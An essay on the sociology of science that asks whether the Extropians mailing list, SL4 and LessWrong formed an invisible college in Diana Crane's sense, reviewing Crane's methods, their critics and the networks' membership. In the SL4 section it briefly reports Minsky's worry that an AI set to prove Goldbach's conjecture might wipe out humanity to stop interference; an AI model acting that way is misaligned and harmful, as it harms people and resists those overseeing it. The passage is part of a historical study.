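# Do the Extropians, SL4 and LessWrong fit Diana Crane's concept of an invisible college?

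## Invisible colleges and the three online networks

In the sociology of science, an invisible college is an informal communication network of productive scientists that links separate groups within one research area. The phrase is more than three centuries old, but the American sociologist Diana Crane gave it this meaning in *Invisible Colleges* (1972), which drew on her studies of mathematicians and rural sociologists. She could find these researchers through the journals they published in.

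Some of the earliest sustained discussion of AI risk, the danger that very capable artificial intelligence could gravely harm humanity, took place on two e-mail lists, the Extropians list and SL4, and on the web forum LessWrong. The people who wrote there lived far apart and didn't belong to the same department, but some of them read one another's work and argued over the same problems for years. Whether they formed an invisible college in Crane's sense depends on how she defined the term and what the three networks were like.

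### From Boyle's letters to Crane's definition

The phrase "invisible college" comes from Robert Boyle. In October 1646, aged nineteen, he wrote to his former tutor in Paris that the "cornerstones" of the Invisible College, which its members called the Philosophical College, sometimes honoured him with their company. MacTutor's *The Royal Society* quotes the letter and Boyle's remark that the College "values no knowledge but that it has a tendency to use".

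Historians disagree about who belonged to the Invisible College. MacTutor treats its members as part of the circle that the mathematician John Wallis remembered from London in about 1645. That circle met weekly on a fixed day, had rules and a penalty, and collected money for experiments; the Royal Society grew out of it in 1660. Webster (1974), in *New Light on the Invisible College*, regarded the group's identity as unresolved and placed the College among a range of informal scientific groups that preceded the Society. He also observed that people had come to apply the grandiose title "almost indiscriminately" to any informal group of scientists, which is a reason for caution in applying it to a mailing list.

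Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, revived the phrase "invisible college" in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). According to *Social Research Glossary* (Harvey, 2012), Price argued that universities were training more and more scientists, papers were multiplying and specialities kept splitting, so researchers could no longer keep up with a field by reading. Scientists responded by forming groups of at most about a hundred, roughly as many people as anyone can deal with personally. They sent each other preprints (papers not yet in print) and rougher drafts. They also travelled a circuit of research centres and summer schools, working briefly with several colleagues at each, until after a few years everyone who mattered had worked with everyone else. Membership brought prestige, and members felt more loyal to the group than to the institution that employed them.

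The scientists Price wrote about were very different from Boyle's friends, and *Little Science, Big Science* is about the change from one to the other. *Social Media and the Production of Knowledge*, an article on science and the web, describes the early-modern colleges in Price's story as circles of "scientific amateurs and enthusiasts" who wrote each other letters. By 1963, "invisible college" meant a professional elite. Crane built her concept on this later meaning, but much of the phrase's appeal as a description of online groups comes from the earlier one.

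Price had not shown that his groups existed, and *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974), a study of how physicists learned to build a new kind of laser, calls them "hypothesized". To find out whether they did, Price invited several researchers, including Crane, to a small conference in his office. In *How Scientists Communicate*, Crane (1989) recalled that they wanted to know whether scientists talked to one another about their research and formed groups in some meaningful sense, or only read each other's papers.

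Crane concluded that a research area, meaning the people who publish on one fairly narrow problem, contains small clusters, such as a professor with some students or a few regular co-authors. Most people in a cluster deal mainly with each other, but a few very productive ones also keep up with their counterparts in other clusters. News travels and newcomers enter the area through these few people, who make up the invisible college together with the contacts between them. It is therefore smaller than the research area, and people who merely share an enthusiasm would not qualify. Its members also bring in ideas from other areas, which is why Crane contrasted it with a school, a closed group that follows one leader's ideas and resists outside influence. She later called the model "in a sense, highly speculative" and her early data very limited, though she thought that most subsequent studies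 had supported it.

### The Extropians list

The Extropians, the oldest of the three networks, began with a magazine. Max More, an Englishman who had come to Los Angeles to study philosophy, developed the Extropian outlook there with Tom Morrow, and the first issue of *Extropy* appeared in 1988. They used "extropy", their opposite of entropy, to mean growth in intelligence, order and vitality. Extropians were transhumanists who wanted to use technology to overcome the biological limits of human life, including death. The magazine's subtitle was first "Vaccine For Future Shock" and later "Journal of Transhumanist Thought", according to Deku-shrub, a LessWrong user who pieced together most of the issues up to 1996.

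More ran the Extropy Institute, which published the magazine, held conferences and, from 1991, kept an e-mail list. He recalled in a comment on the newsletter The Roots of Progress that two graduate students with no money had started the institute. His notice to subscribers, More (1997), in *Extropy Institute information*, explains how the list worked. A reader joined by sending a one-line command to a program, and then received every message posted to the list by e-mail. A web archive kept copies. The notice includes machine intelligence among many subjects, along with life extension, smart drugs, nanotechnology, encryption, electronic money and the abolition of income tax. Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of AI research, gave the keynote at the institute's second conference, in Santa Monica in June 1995.

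The Extropians' mailing list mattered more than their office, which was a room in More's apartment. McClellan (1995), in *The Tomorrow People*, a newspaper portrait, called the list the movement's real meeting place and counted about 360 paid-up members, with another 500 people checking the list. Traffic varied widely. NetSurfer (1994), in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*, forwarded figures for a quiet period in which 21 people posted 24 messages. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, which introduces a browsable copy of the archive, counts some 130,000 messages by 2,000 authors over about eight years, or roughly 45 a day. It repeats Wikipedia's list of notable members, including Minsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the cryptographer Hal Finney, Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Being named there does not show how much a person wrote, or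 to whom. After technical trouble, the mailing list moved to a new platform as extropy-chat, where it still runs.

### SL4

Yudkowsky, a young writer on AI, thought the Extropians list was brilliant but rather useless. In *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), he reported three standing complaints about it: members talked too little about what to do now, nobody had the resources to do it, and too many posts were poor. He was announcing a smaller list for people who wanted to hasten the Singularity, the point at which technology produces minds greater than human ones, and he called the Extropians list its "original parent".

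SL4 followed within a year. The name stands for Shock Level Four, the top of a scale Yudkowsky had devised for how strange a future a person can contemplate calmly. One history on LessWrong puts its creation at around 2001, but this is too late: *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first message to 6 February 2000, and Greg A (2000), in *Re: [SL4] washington post article*, was answering a post sent to the list's address that March. Like the older list, SL4 delivered messages by e-mail and had a public web archive. It was narrower, though. Its subjects were transhumanism, superintelligent AI and existential risks, those that threaten humanity's survival or its whole future. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described it as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one, with a preference for advanced subjects. (The chat in question took place on a server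 that the Extropy Institute lent him.)

Yudkowsky (2000), *Re: 'friendly AI' research*, a message from October of that year, gives some idea of the traffic. Yudkowsky was then the research fellow of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which was three months old and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He reports that he and Ben Goertzel, who was building an AI system called Webmind, had traded comments on SL4 about Friendly AI, meaning AI designed to remain benevolent towards people. Goertzel had read *Coding a Transhuman AI*, Yudkowsky's work on AI design. They were putting off a fuller discussion until Yudkowsky could read the newly released Webmind documents and Goertzel could read the Friendly AI section of Yudkowsky's work, which was not yet published. Goertzel expected an AI's intelligence to grow slowly, within a human economy, while Yudkowsky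 thought it more likely to rise very quickly.

The same message describes a meeting at which Minsky heard Yudkowsky speak. Minsky had said he worried that an AI told to solve Goldbach's conjecture, a problem about prime numbers, might wipe out humanity to stop anyone from interfering. Yudkowsky considered this a beginner's stage of thinking about the problem. He found Minsky uninterested in discussing it and dismissed him.

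By spring 2011 SL4 was defunct. A subscriber who proposed formally closing it estimated that LessWrong was about a thousand times more active.

### Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

The blog Overcoming Bias came between SL4 and LessWrong. Hanson started it in November 2006, and he and Yudkowsky were its main authors. It was about errors in human judgement and how to correct them. A few people write a blog's posts, but anyone with a browser can read them and comment, so a blog reached different readers than a mailing list. One contributor to both SL4 and Overcoming Bias later explained that he had put his ideas in comments on the blog instead of posting them to SL4 because he expected that many potential readers would not bother subscribing to a list.

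Yudkowsky founded LessWrong early in 2009, with his Overcoming Bias posts as its first content, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's own blog. According to LessWrong's *history of less wrong*, some of the first users came from SL4, and the site had more than 15,000 page views a day at its peak. It ran on software like Reddit's, which let any member write and let readers vote posts and comments up or down. In *everything-list and the Singularity*, Wei Dai told members of his own mailing list that Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute sponsored LessWrong and that Yudkowsky effectively "owned" it.

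LessWrong's declared subject was rationality, meaning how to form accurate beliefs and act well on them. By the site's own account, Yudkowsky started it because of his work on AI risk. He had largely stopped posting on SL4 to work on AI safety directly, made less progress than he wanted, and decided to teach the habits of thought that such research would need, hoping to find and train people to do it.

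According to an entry on the EA Forum, a site of the effective altruism movement, posting on LessWrong declined from about 2013, after Yudkowsky turned to fiction and the popular contributor Scott Alexander left for his own blog. By 2015 activity was a fraction of what it had been. A full-time team relaunched the site in late 2017, and it recovered. LessWrong has therefore had at least two periods under different management, and evidence from one may not hold for the other.

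### Why the comparison tempts, and why it is doubtful

Much of this resembles Price's account of invisible colleges. Yudkowsky and Goertzel exchanged comments by e-mail and planned to discuss the work further once Goertzel had seen a section not yet published, which is close to what Price's scientists did with preprints. Members lived far apart and met at occasional conferences, and many seem to have cared more about the network than about their employers. The founding of new lists also has a parallel in Price's argument, since Yudkowsky responded to the noise on a large list by setting up a smaller, select one alongside it.

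AI safety is now a research field, and some people who helped build its first institutes had been on these lists. *A double feature on the extropians*, a pair of essays on the group, credits it with wide influence on the intellectual culture of the internet. Max More goes further, saying that people from the Extropian community "developed AI and neural nets". He is not a neutral source, and his claim is too strong, since research on neural networks began decades before his magazine. It is much easier to believe that people on the list discussed ideas which others later took seriously, but this does not show that their discussions caused the later work.

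One objection to calling these networks invisible colleges is that many members had no credential, meaning a doctorate, an academic post or a record of refereed publication in a relevant field. McClellan found programmers, philosophy graduates and libertarians alongside the researchers, and the institute was advertised by More as open to all who shared its goals, "not just professional scientists". Members also published little in journals, where Crane looked for her scientists. A list that covered cryonics, tax and space colonisation was not a research area in the ordinary sense, and a group of 2,000 authors is twenty times the size of Price's largest.

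None of this rules out an invisible college. Crane's college is only part of a research area, so a small one might have existed inside a large, mixed list, and most of the 2,000 would then be irrelevant. But this reply shows how easily the concept can be stretched. Harvey complains that its terms are loose enough to allow almost any description of a field in hindsight, and a researcher who can pick whichever dozen people look most like a college will always find one.

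Whether the three networks fit Crane's concept depends largely on who is to be counted, which has to be settled in advance, and on whether those people were working on one fairly narrow problem. If they seldom wrote for journals, their productivity and their influence on outsiders would have to be shown in some other way. It also matters whether the leading members of separate groups dealt with one another or mostly read the same posts. Because Yudkowsky wrote in all three networks and founded two of them, Crane's own contrast is relevant, and the report should ask whether outside criticism changed anyone's mind or whether the members had gathered round a leader as a school does. Some other term from sociology may describe them better.

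## How Crane tested for an invisible college

Before looking for an invisible college, Crane defined the research area as the people who had published on the problem she had chosen. She excluded everyone else, however eminent they were or however friendly with those who had published. The main advantage of this rule is that two researchers working from the same bibliography would arrive at the same list of names.

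Crane applied her test to the part of rural sociology that studied how farmers take up new seed, equipment and methods, and to the theory of finite groups, a branch of algebra concerned with symmetry. Harvey, citing Robin Teigland, gives figures of 221 authors in rural sociology and 102 in mathematics. An applied social science and a very pure kind of mathematics have few habits in common, so a pattern found in both would be hard to attribute to either discipline alone.

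The rural sociologists were probably a good group in which to look for an invisible college, because they lived in the same part of the country and worked on one problem with one model study to imitate. Valente's 1995 history of their subject begins with Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross of Iowa State University, who developed a way of studying diffusion, the spread of a new practice through a population. Other rural sociologists in the Midwest adopted it in the 1950s and 1960s.

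### Recording ties and sorting authors

In a 1969 article in the *American Sociological Review*, Crane gave two conditions for inferring that a research area has a social organisation. Its authors should have more ties with one another than with people who have not published in it. They should also differ in how much they take part in the area's social life. If everyone dealt with everyone else equally, there would be many ties but no centre, and no reason to speak of a productive few.

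Crane mailed the authors a questionnaire and gathered information on several kinds of tie, including informal discussion, published collaboration, thesis supervision and intellectual influence. These ties may link different people. For example, a student may hardly speak to a supervisor after finishing the thesis, and a researcher may owe an idea to someone she has never met. Collins quotes Crane's view that the indicators, used separately and then together, give "a fairly complete picture" of how the members of an area are related. He complains that she never showed the separate networks, so readers could not see where they differed.

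Crane then sorted the authors by how much they had published in the area and whether they had stayed in it. The figures below come from *Diana Crane* (2011), a blog post that summarises the article.

| Group | Papers in the area | Still working in it? | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| High producers | More than 10 | Yes | 8 |
| Medium producers | 4 to 10 | Yes | 11 |
| Aspirants | Fewer than 4 | Yes | 33 |
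| Defectors | 4 to 10 | No | 9 |
| Transients | Fewer than 4 | No | 86 |

There is no group for high producers who left, because none did. The five groups add up to 147 people, two-thirds of the 221 authors. The other 74 are most likely missing because they did not return a questionnaire.

Transients made up 59 per cent of these authors, and only 19 authors, or 13 per cent, had written at least four papers and were still working on the problem. Crane chose the cut-offs of four and ten papers herself, however, and different ones would have given a larger or smaller core.

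### Finding indirect ties

Two researchers who have never met may still be connected through a third. To find these connections, Crane used a method that the sociologist James Coleman had developed. It starts from a table with one row and one column for each person, in which a 1 means that the person in the row named the person in the column. Suppose that, of four researchers, A names B, B names C, and D names C.

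| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each of the four could name the other three, so there are 4 × 3 = 12 possible ordered pairs. The order matters because A may name B without B naming A. Three of the twelve pairs have a direct link, which is 25 per cent.

Multiplying the table by itself, as a matrix, gives the links that take two steps. To find out whether A reaches C in this way, one goes through every possible go-between, multiplies A's entry for that person by that person's entry for C, and adds up the results:

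(A to A × A to C) + (A to B × B to C) + (A to C × C to C) + (A to D × D to C) = 0 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 1

A reaches C through B. No other pair has a two-step link, because B and D name only C, and C names nobody. So 4 of the 12 pairs, or 33 per cent, are linked within two steps. Multiplying again would reveal any three-step links, but this example has none.

Three of the four linked pairs include C. If C left, only the link between A and B would remain, and D would be connected to no one. Crane looked for people in C's position and wanted to know whether they also published the most.

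The method also distinguishes a chain of influence from an audience. If A, B and D all named C and nobody else, 3 of the 12 pairs would again have a direct link, but multiplying the table would add no indirect links. A popular writer whose readers ignore one another produces this pattern. An invisible college would need several people like C, in different clusters, who named each other.

A high overall figure for indirect ties is only limited evidence of social organisation, because such ties also arise by chance. If 147 people each named three of the others at random, a typical person would reach roughly four-fifths of the group within five steps. Which people the paths run through is therefore more informative than how many pairs they connect.

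### What Crane found among the rural sociologists

By a simple count, Crane's own case did not meet her first condition. According to *Diana Crane*, 49% of the rural sociologists' choices went to insiders, who had published in the area, and 51% went to outsiders, who had not.

The result looks better for Crane given how many people could be chosen. About half the choices went to a group of at most 221 authors, while the other half could go to anyone else, including the rest of the sociology profession. Any given insider was therefore much more likely to be chosen than any given outsider. Crane also argued that no group of outsiders could have influenced the area as much as its own members did, because outsiders were less likely to be named repeatedly and only one was named more than ten times. This argument is reasonable, but it replaces a test of how many ties insiders have with a test of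 how concentrated those ties are. An online network whose members had half their ties elsewhere would do no worse than Crane's sociologists.

An even split may be normal. Harvey notes that Price had found a similar split in citations, where about half of those in each new group of papers went to a small network of other papers and the rest seemed to be scattered at random through the literature.

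The evidence was clearer for Crane's other condition, that authors should differ in how much they took part. High and medium producers had more ties within their own groups than the aspirants had within theirs. The remaining authors directed a large share of their choices to the high producers, who had also written papers with many members of the area and supervised the theses of others. Crane found that a tie with even one highly productive scientist brought a less productive one into a large network of influence and communication.

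She compared this arrangement with a social circle, Charles Kadushin's term for a group with no clear boundary whose members associate more with each other than with outsiders. Each member knows a few of the others but never all of them, and may be influenced by people he has not met.

The finding is less striking than it first appears, though, because output and centrality are related. Somebody with eleven papers on a subject has had more chances to gain co-authors and students than somebody with one, and would probably receive more choices even if the area had no college. Respondents may also prefer to mention famous colleagues. Crane admitted this in a passage that Collins quotes, but kept using her measures because she knew of no others as good.

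### Growth by recruitment

Crane's boldest claim was that scientific knowledge grows along a logistic curve, shaped like a stretched-out S, because scientists pass new ideas on to one another. *Publication growth in science*, a chapter on the measurement of research, traces this model to Price and divides the curve into a slow start, a period of fast exponential growth and a slowdown towards an upper limit.

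A curve of this kind appears when people join through contact with those who have already joined, and when the supply of possible recruits is limited. If N is the number of authors so far, K is the upper limit and r is the rate of recruitment, then the number who join in a year is

rN(1 − N/K).

Suppose the limit is 200 authors and r is 0.5. When there are 10 authors, about 5 people join in a year because there are few authors to recruit them. When there are 100, 25 join. When there are 190, about 5 join because hardly anyone is left to recruit.

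If people came to the problem separately, through their own reading, the number of newcomers would not depend on how many authors there already were, and growth would be linear. According to Harvey, Crane associated linear growth with areas where researchers had little or no personal contact. She therefore used the shape of the growth curve as evidence that researchers in an area influenced one another.

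A second study from 1969 gave the idea some support. *La diffusion des innovations scientifiques* (Crane-Hervé and Lécuyer 1969) reports an analysis by Crane, here under a double surname, of every publication over twenty-five years in one problem area in sociology. About a third of the innovations dated from the area's early stages, when only 5 per cent of its authors had published, and both the production and the acceptance of innovations fell in the last decade. The most widely used innovations seemed to have spread by personal influence through a steadily expanding network of adopters, and they had to be associated with highly visible scientists to spread this way. So the earliest and best-known scientists had an influence far beyond their numbers, as the theory requires. However, Crane inferred personal influence from publications, and the same pattern could arise if everyone read the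 best-known papers.

The sociologist Warren Hagstrom, who reviewed Crane's book, did not think her graphs supported the logistic curve. He observed that straight or exponential lines fitted most of them "just as well" (quoted in Chubin's *Beyond Invisible Colleges*, 1985). The example shows how this can happen. When there are 10 authors, the upper limit reduces the yearly intake by only 5 per cent, so the logistic curve begins almost exponentially. Between 80 and 120 authors, the intake stays between 24 and 25 a year, so the curve is almost straight. A reader has to see the whole S to distinguish it from the other two lines, and in a small area a few papers more or less in any year can hide the bends.

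Nigel Gilbert and Steve Woolgar questioned which publications should go into the graph in the first place. As Chubin explains their criticism, research areas have no natural edges, so the shape of any curve depends on the criteria for including papers. Those criteria also affect who appears central. If a count of the farming studies also included work on how doctors adopt new drugs, some of the high producers might no longer stand out. In a 1975 article with Michael Mulkay, Gilbert and Woolgar treated research networks as loose groupings whose members keep moving into and out of neighbouring problems. Crane later cited that article among the studies that had borne out her book. It supports her view that such networks exist, but gives less support for drawing exact boundaries around them.

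Even a perfect S-curve would not show that recruitment produced it. Harvey complains that research on invisible colleges generally looks only at what happens inside science, and Crane's rural sociologists illustrate his point. Valente reports that they had lost interest in diffusion by the late 1960s, partly because they thought most of the interesting questions had been answered, and partly because American farms were producing too much and support for research on getting farmers to adopt new methods dried up. That loss of support would also have made a curve of their publications level off, whatever the state of their personal contacts.

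Another weakness, which Crane pointed out in her 1989 recollections, is that her model described change over time but the empirical studies were done at a single point in time. Publication dates can show when an area grew, and a questionnaire sent out once records the ties people remember when they answer it, but neither shows directly that the ties came before the growth.

Hagstrom also suggested that an area might look weakly organised because the researcher had studied it very early or very late in its development, or because no discipline had yet accepted it. The early discussion of AI risk had no journal or department of its own around 2000, so sparse ties at that date would be weaker evidence against an invisible college than sparse ties in an established speciality.

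### What a questionnaire misses

Collins's more basic objection was that people cannot report everything they have learned or who they learned it from. Part of any knowledge is tacit, meaning that the people who have it cannot fully put it into words. People who solve equations know that *x* means the same in chalk as in ink, but they never had a lesson on it and could not name who taught them. If members of a research group share tacit knowledge, a questionnaire about their sources of information will miss it.

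Collins illustrated the point with the TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the device in 1970, and by the summer of 1971 he had located seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports. The successful laboratories had learned through visits and telephone calls or by taking on someone from a laboratory that already had a working laser.

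The people who passed on the skill did not fully understand it either. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely, which it could not manage. An American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail, which worked well. Nobody could have listed this knowledge on a form, because the people who had it did not know which parts of it mattered.

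Collins doubted that questionnaires were reliable even for knowledge that people can put into words. Some of Crane's respondents had been unable or unwilling to say which scientists had influenced them, but she thought a questionnaire would at least reveal the most important influences. Collins replied with the sociologist Mark Granovetter's argument about weak ties, which are ties between people who know each other only slightly. Close colleagues tend to know the same people and hear the same news, so when two groups are joined by a single link, it is usually a weak one. Ideas from another field are therefore likely to arrive through an acquaintance, whom the respondent may well forget to mention. This is a particular problem for Crane because her concept is about links between separate groups.

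The laser builders also show that working on the same problem does not create a network. One government laboratory was well ahead of the others and helped them, but the remaining six hardly co-operated. In eight of the fifteen pairs among those six, the laboratories had not heard of each other's work on the laser. They learned the names from Collins during his interviews but made no new contacts, which he put down mainly to competition.

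It is uncertain how far this applies to people who mainly argued in writing. Collins believed that even the most theoretical knowledge has a tacit part, but his evidence comes from a machine that either worked or did not. A public archive of messages has one advantage over Crane's questionnaire, because it records passing exchanges that participants may have forgotten. But it leaves out private letters, telephone calls and conversations, where Collins would expect much of the important learning to happen.

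### An unsuccessful test

Crane wrote in 1989 that later research had mostly supported her. One exception was a study of educational researchers by West and Hoerr (1985), *Communication and Work Patterns among Productive Scholars in Psycho-Educational Research*. They identified 62 prolific scholars by counting articles in two journals, over ten years for one and twenty for the other. They asked these scholars who had influenced their research and whom they often discussed it with, and combined the answers with citation data. They found that the invisible college hypothesis was "not robustly supported".

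The study is weaker evidence against Crane than it may seem. She started with everyone who had published on one narrow problem and then looked for the most productive of them, whereas West and Hoerr started with productive people from two journals that covered educational research and educational psychology broadly. A specialist on reading and a specialist on examinations might both have been on their list with no reason to talk to each other. Each might even have belonged to a different invisible college, most of whose members published in other journals.

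Their result shows that the most prolific people in a broad field do not necessarily form an invisible college.

### Looser definitions

Later writers changed the definition, mostly by loosening it. Crane herself was not quite consistent. In one passage that Harvey quotes, she required only a communication network of "a subgroup of researchers within a research area", whose members did not have to be productive or link separate groups.

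Leah Lievrouw, a communication scholar, defined an invisible college in 1990 as a set of informal communication relations among scientists or other scholars who share a specific interest or goal. Her definition keeps the personal ties and something like the shared problem, though an interest or goal can be much wider than a research problem. It leaves out the requirement to publish, the productive core, the linking of separate groups, growth and openness to outsiders.

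In *Modeling the Invisible College* (2006), the information scientist Alesia Zuccala described an invisible college as a set of interacting scholars or scientists with similar research interests in a subject speciality. They often publish on it, communicate both formally and informally, and work towards important goals in the subject, even if their institutions are far apart. Zuccala is closer to Crane than Lievrouw is, because she includes a common subject and publication, though she requires only that members publish "often". Like Lievrouw, she does not require a highly productive few who connect separate groups, and she does not make openness or recruitment a condition.

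These changes suited the internet. *Faculty of 1000 and VIVO*, an article on two online services for researchers, describes invisible colleges as having "migrated to a networked environment" of blogs, wikis and social networking sites. But it is still describing researchers who have moved their informal conversations online, and many members of the three networks were not researchers.

Lievrouw's definition requires little more than that a network's members count as scholars and talk to each other about a common interest. Almost any serious discussion group could meet it, so we would learn little from finding that the Extropians, SL4 and LessWrong did. Crane's version is more useful here because a serious discussion group can fail it.

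### A checklist

Crane's definition, procedure and account of growth together give six requirements, though she did not publish them as a checklist. The table adapts these requirements to networks whose members may have written mostly outside journals.

| Requirement | Evidence that a network meets it | Evidence that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Shared problem | Members work for years on one fairly narrow question | The common ground is a general outlook or a long list of topics |
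| Publishing members | Members produce work on the problem that others can find, cite and criticise | They mostly read, or comment in passing |
| Productive core | A few prolific people in different clusters have ties with one another | One prolific person has an audience, or output is spread evenly |
| Personal ties | Records show discussion, joint work, supervision or acknowledged influence | People only belong to the same list or read the same posts |
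| Openness to outsiders | Ideas and criticism from other fields change what members do | Members reject or ignore outside work |
| Growth by recruitment | Newcomers take up the problem through contact with existing members | They arrive independently, or because of publicity or money |

Some of the requirements should count more than others. The productive core and the personal ties come straight from Crane's definition, so a network without them would not be an invisible college in her sense. Publishing is harder to judge, because Crane used journal articles both to find the researchers and as a sign of their productivity, and another kind of written work might serve both purposes. On openness, Harvey quotes Crane's view that "some degree of closure is necessary" if knowledge is to accumulate, so a network that turned away some outside ideas could still qualify. Growth by recruitment should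 count least, because many other things can produce the same growth curve. Evidence that particular people talked with a member before their first work on the problem would still count for something.

Crane could write to her sociologists and ask whom they talked to. If a mailing list's private correspondence has disappeared and nobody has questioned its members, it may be right to record their personal ties as unknown, because missing records are not evidence that the group fails the test.

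## Deciding who belonged, and who had credentials

Someone applying Crane's test to the three networks could count everyone who subscribed, everyone who posted, or only the people who wrote about AI risk, and that choice could determine the result in advance. Most people who read a mailing list have no recorded tie with anyone on it, so counting all subscribers would make almost any network look disconnected. Counting everyone who posted would include hundreds of people who wrote about vitamins or gun laws and had no particular reason to talk to those who wrote about AI.

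Crane counted only authors who had published on her chosen problem, which favours the narrowest of these populations. A reasonable version of her rule would include anyone who wrote at least one post, article or paper mainly about how advanced AI could harm humanity or how to prevent that harm, even if they never joined any of the three networks. An analyst who started from a mailing list's members would find ties only between members, because nobody else would be counted.

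This rule takes more work to apply than Crane's. She could take her names from a bibliography, but here someone has to read the posts, and two readers may disagree about whether a message on robot psychology belongs. They could at least classify the same sample separately and report how often they agreed.

### How much of the discussion was about AI

On the Extropians list, AI was one subject among many. *Extropians*, an index to the list's archive for August 2000, covers 1,633 messages under more than 300 subject lines. Members wrote about statins, telomerase and the safety of tofu. They argued over copyright, handgun law, genetically modified crops and Carnivore, the FBI's system for intercepting e-mail. They also discussed the Kosovo war, newly discovered planets and how to pay artists.

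Only three of the subject lines contain "AI". One is about mathematical proofs, one about whether nanotechnology could arrive before AI, and one about robotic aliens. Perhaps a dozen more concern robots, the Turing test or the Singularity, and none plainly refers to a danger from AI. Yudkowsky's name appears in more subject lines than "AI", partly because he was thinking of changing his name.

Subject lines are only a rough guide, though. The index does not show how many messages each subject attracted, and conversations changed topic. A thread about extrasensory perception in the Turing test, for example, turned into one about mysticism. The month may also be untypical, because SL4 had opened six months earlier and may already have drawn away some of the people most interested in AI. In September 1998, Hanson, Finney and others had argued on the Extropians list about when the Singularity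 would come, in response to Vernor Vinge, the novelist and mathematician who had popularised the idea. A fair estimate of AI's share would require reading the messages from several months in different years.

SL4 covered a narrower range of subjects than the Extropians list, as Wei Dai's posts illustrate. He wrote in all three networks, and *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* records the threads he started. On the Extropians list, between 1997 and 2003, he opened discussions of personal identity, the thermodynamics of Dyson shells (hypothetical structures built around stars), a market approach to terrorism and the cost of weapons inspections in Iraq. His SL4 threads, from 2002 to 2008, include "supergoal stability", "'friendly' humans?", "SIAI's direction" (the Singularity Institute's), "answers I'd like from an SI" (a superintelligence) and "prove your source code". Even the more abstract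 ones, on uncertainty in mathematics or on whether rational agents would merge, matter for designing an artificial mind.

The titles of Dai's threads fit Yudkowsky's description of SL4 as a list with a topic focus, and they make SL4 the best candidate of the three for something like a research area. One person's threads are not a representative sample of a list, and Dai may have saved his thoughts on AI for SL4 because people there wanted to read them, but a narrower list would lead its members to do roughly that.

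LessWrong again covered a broad range of topics. In 2011 Dai asked its users what bad clothes signal about a person, and in 2012 he posted an argument against the term "AI risk". In LessWrong's 2012 census, 160 respondents (13.5 per cent) chose unfriendly AI as the disaster most likely to kill more than 90 per cent of humanity before 2100. More chose an engineered pandemic or environmental collapse. One respondent wrote that AI theorists and people interested in social skills were "on the same site, not noticing each other".

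AI later took up much more of the site, but in the 2024 census only 62 of 260 people considered themselves members of the AI alignment community, which works on making AI systems do what people intend. Another 75 answered "sorta" and 123 answered no. The census organiser said that he skipped most of the posts about AI. Neither LessWrong nor the Extropians list was therefore a research area in Crane's sense, although each may have contained part of one.

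### Regular posters and famous names

*An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* copies Wikipedia's list of notable Extropians, which also includes Julian Assange, who founded WikiLeaks, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and Eric Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology. Some of those listed argued on the mailing list for years, while others may only have received the messages.

Dai belongs with the regulars, since he started more than twenty threads on the list in six years. Surviving messages show that Finney, Hanson and Yudkowsky also wrote there. Drexler is harder to place. He was one of seven Extropians who in 1995 gave dates by which they expected various technologies, so he had some connection with the group, but a forecast isn't evidence that he took part in the list's arguments. Minsky gave a keynote speech to the Extropians, but that isn't evidence that he took part in the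 arguments either. Neither should be counted as a member of an invisible college just because he is well known.

The opposite mistake is to overlook regular participants who never became famous. McClellan interviewed Romana Machado, who tested and repaired software for Apple's Newton handheld computer and had released a free program for hiding encrypted messages. She went by "Mistress Romana" on the list. Another Extropian he met, Regina Pancake, built props for science-fiction films and television. Neither had a research post. Under the rule adapted from Crane, they would count only if they had written about AI risk, whatever their occupations.

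Nobody can now identify all the early posters. In June 1999 Harvey Newstrom, who had subscribed for longer than Yudkowsky, told him that the mailing list had originally been open only to paying members, who could not copy its messages to anyone else, and that nobody had archived the early days. Yudkowsky replied, more or less joking, that the loss was worse than the burning of the library of Alexandria. About five years of messages were gone, from the time when More and his friends gathered their first members. A count made now would miss anyone who wrote about AI on the list in 1992 and then left.

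*An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* makes the surviving archive easier to use by letting readers find all of an author's messages and filter messages by keyword. A search for "AI" could produce a first list of authors, but somebody would have to check it by reading the messages. The search would miss people who wrote about "superintelligence" or "the Powers", a term for godlike minds that some Extropians took from Vinge's fiction, and it would include many who mentioned AI only in passing.

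### The training of eight well-known writers

People sometimes describe the early discussion of AI risk as the work of amateurs. The table gives the training of eight of the best-known people connected with the three networks, and what they did while the networks were active.

| Person | Training | Occupation at the time | Credential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max More | Oxford degree in philosophy, politics and economics; doctorate in philosophy, University of Southern California, 1995 | Ran the Extropy Institute | From 1995 |
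| Robin Hanson | Master's degrees in physics and the philosophy of science; doctorate in social science, Caltech, 1997 | AI researcher at Lockheed and NASA, then graduate student, then economist at George Mason University | Yes |
| Nick Bostrom | Doctorate in philosophy, London School of Economics, 2000 | Graduate student, then taught at Yale, then Oxford | From about 2000 |
| Eric Drexler | Doctorate in molecular nanotechnology, MIT, 1991 | Foresight Institute, which he co-founded | Yes |
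| Ben Goertzel | Doctorate in mathematics, Temple University, 1989 | University teacher, then AI entrepreneur | Yes |
| Hal Finney | Engineering degree, Caltech, 1979 | Programmer on the encryption program PGP | No |
| Wei Dai | Computer science degree, University of Washington | Cryptography programmer, at Microsoft for a time | No |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Left school before high school; no degree | Singularity Institute, from 2000 | No |

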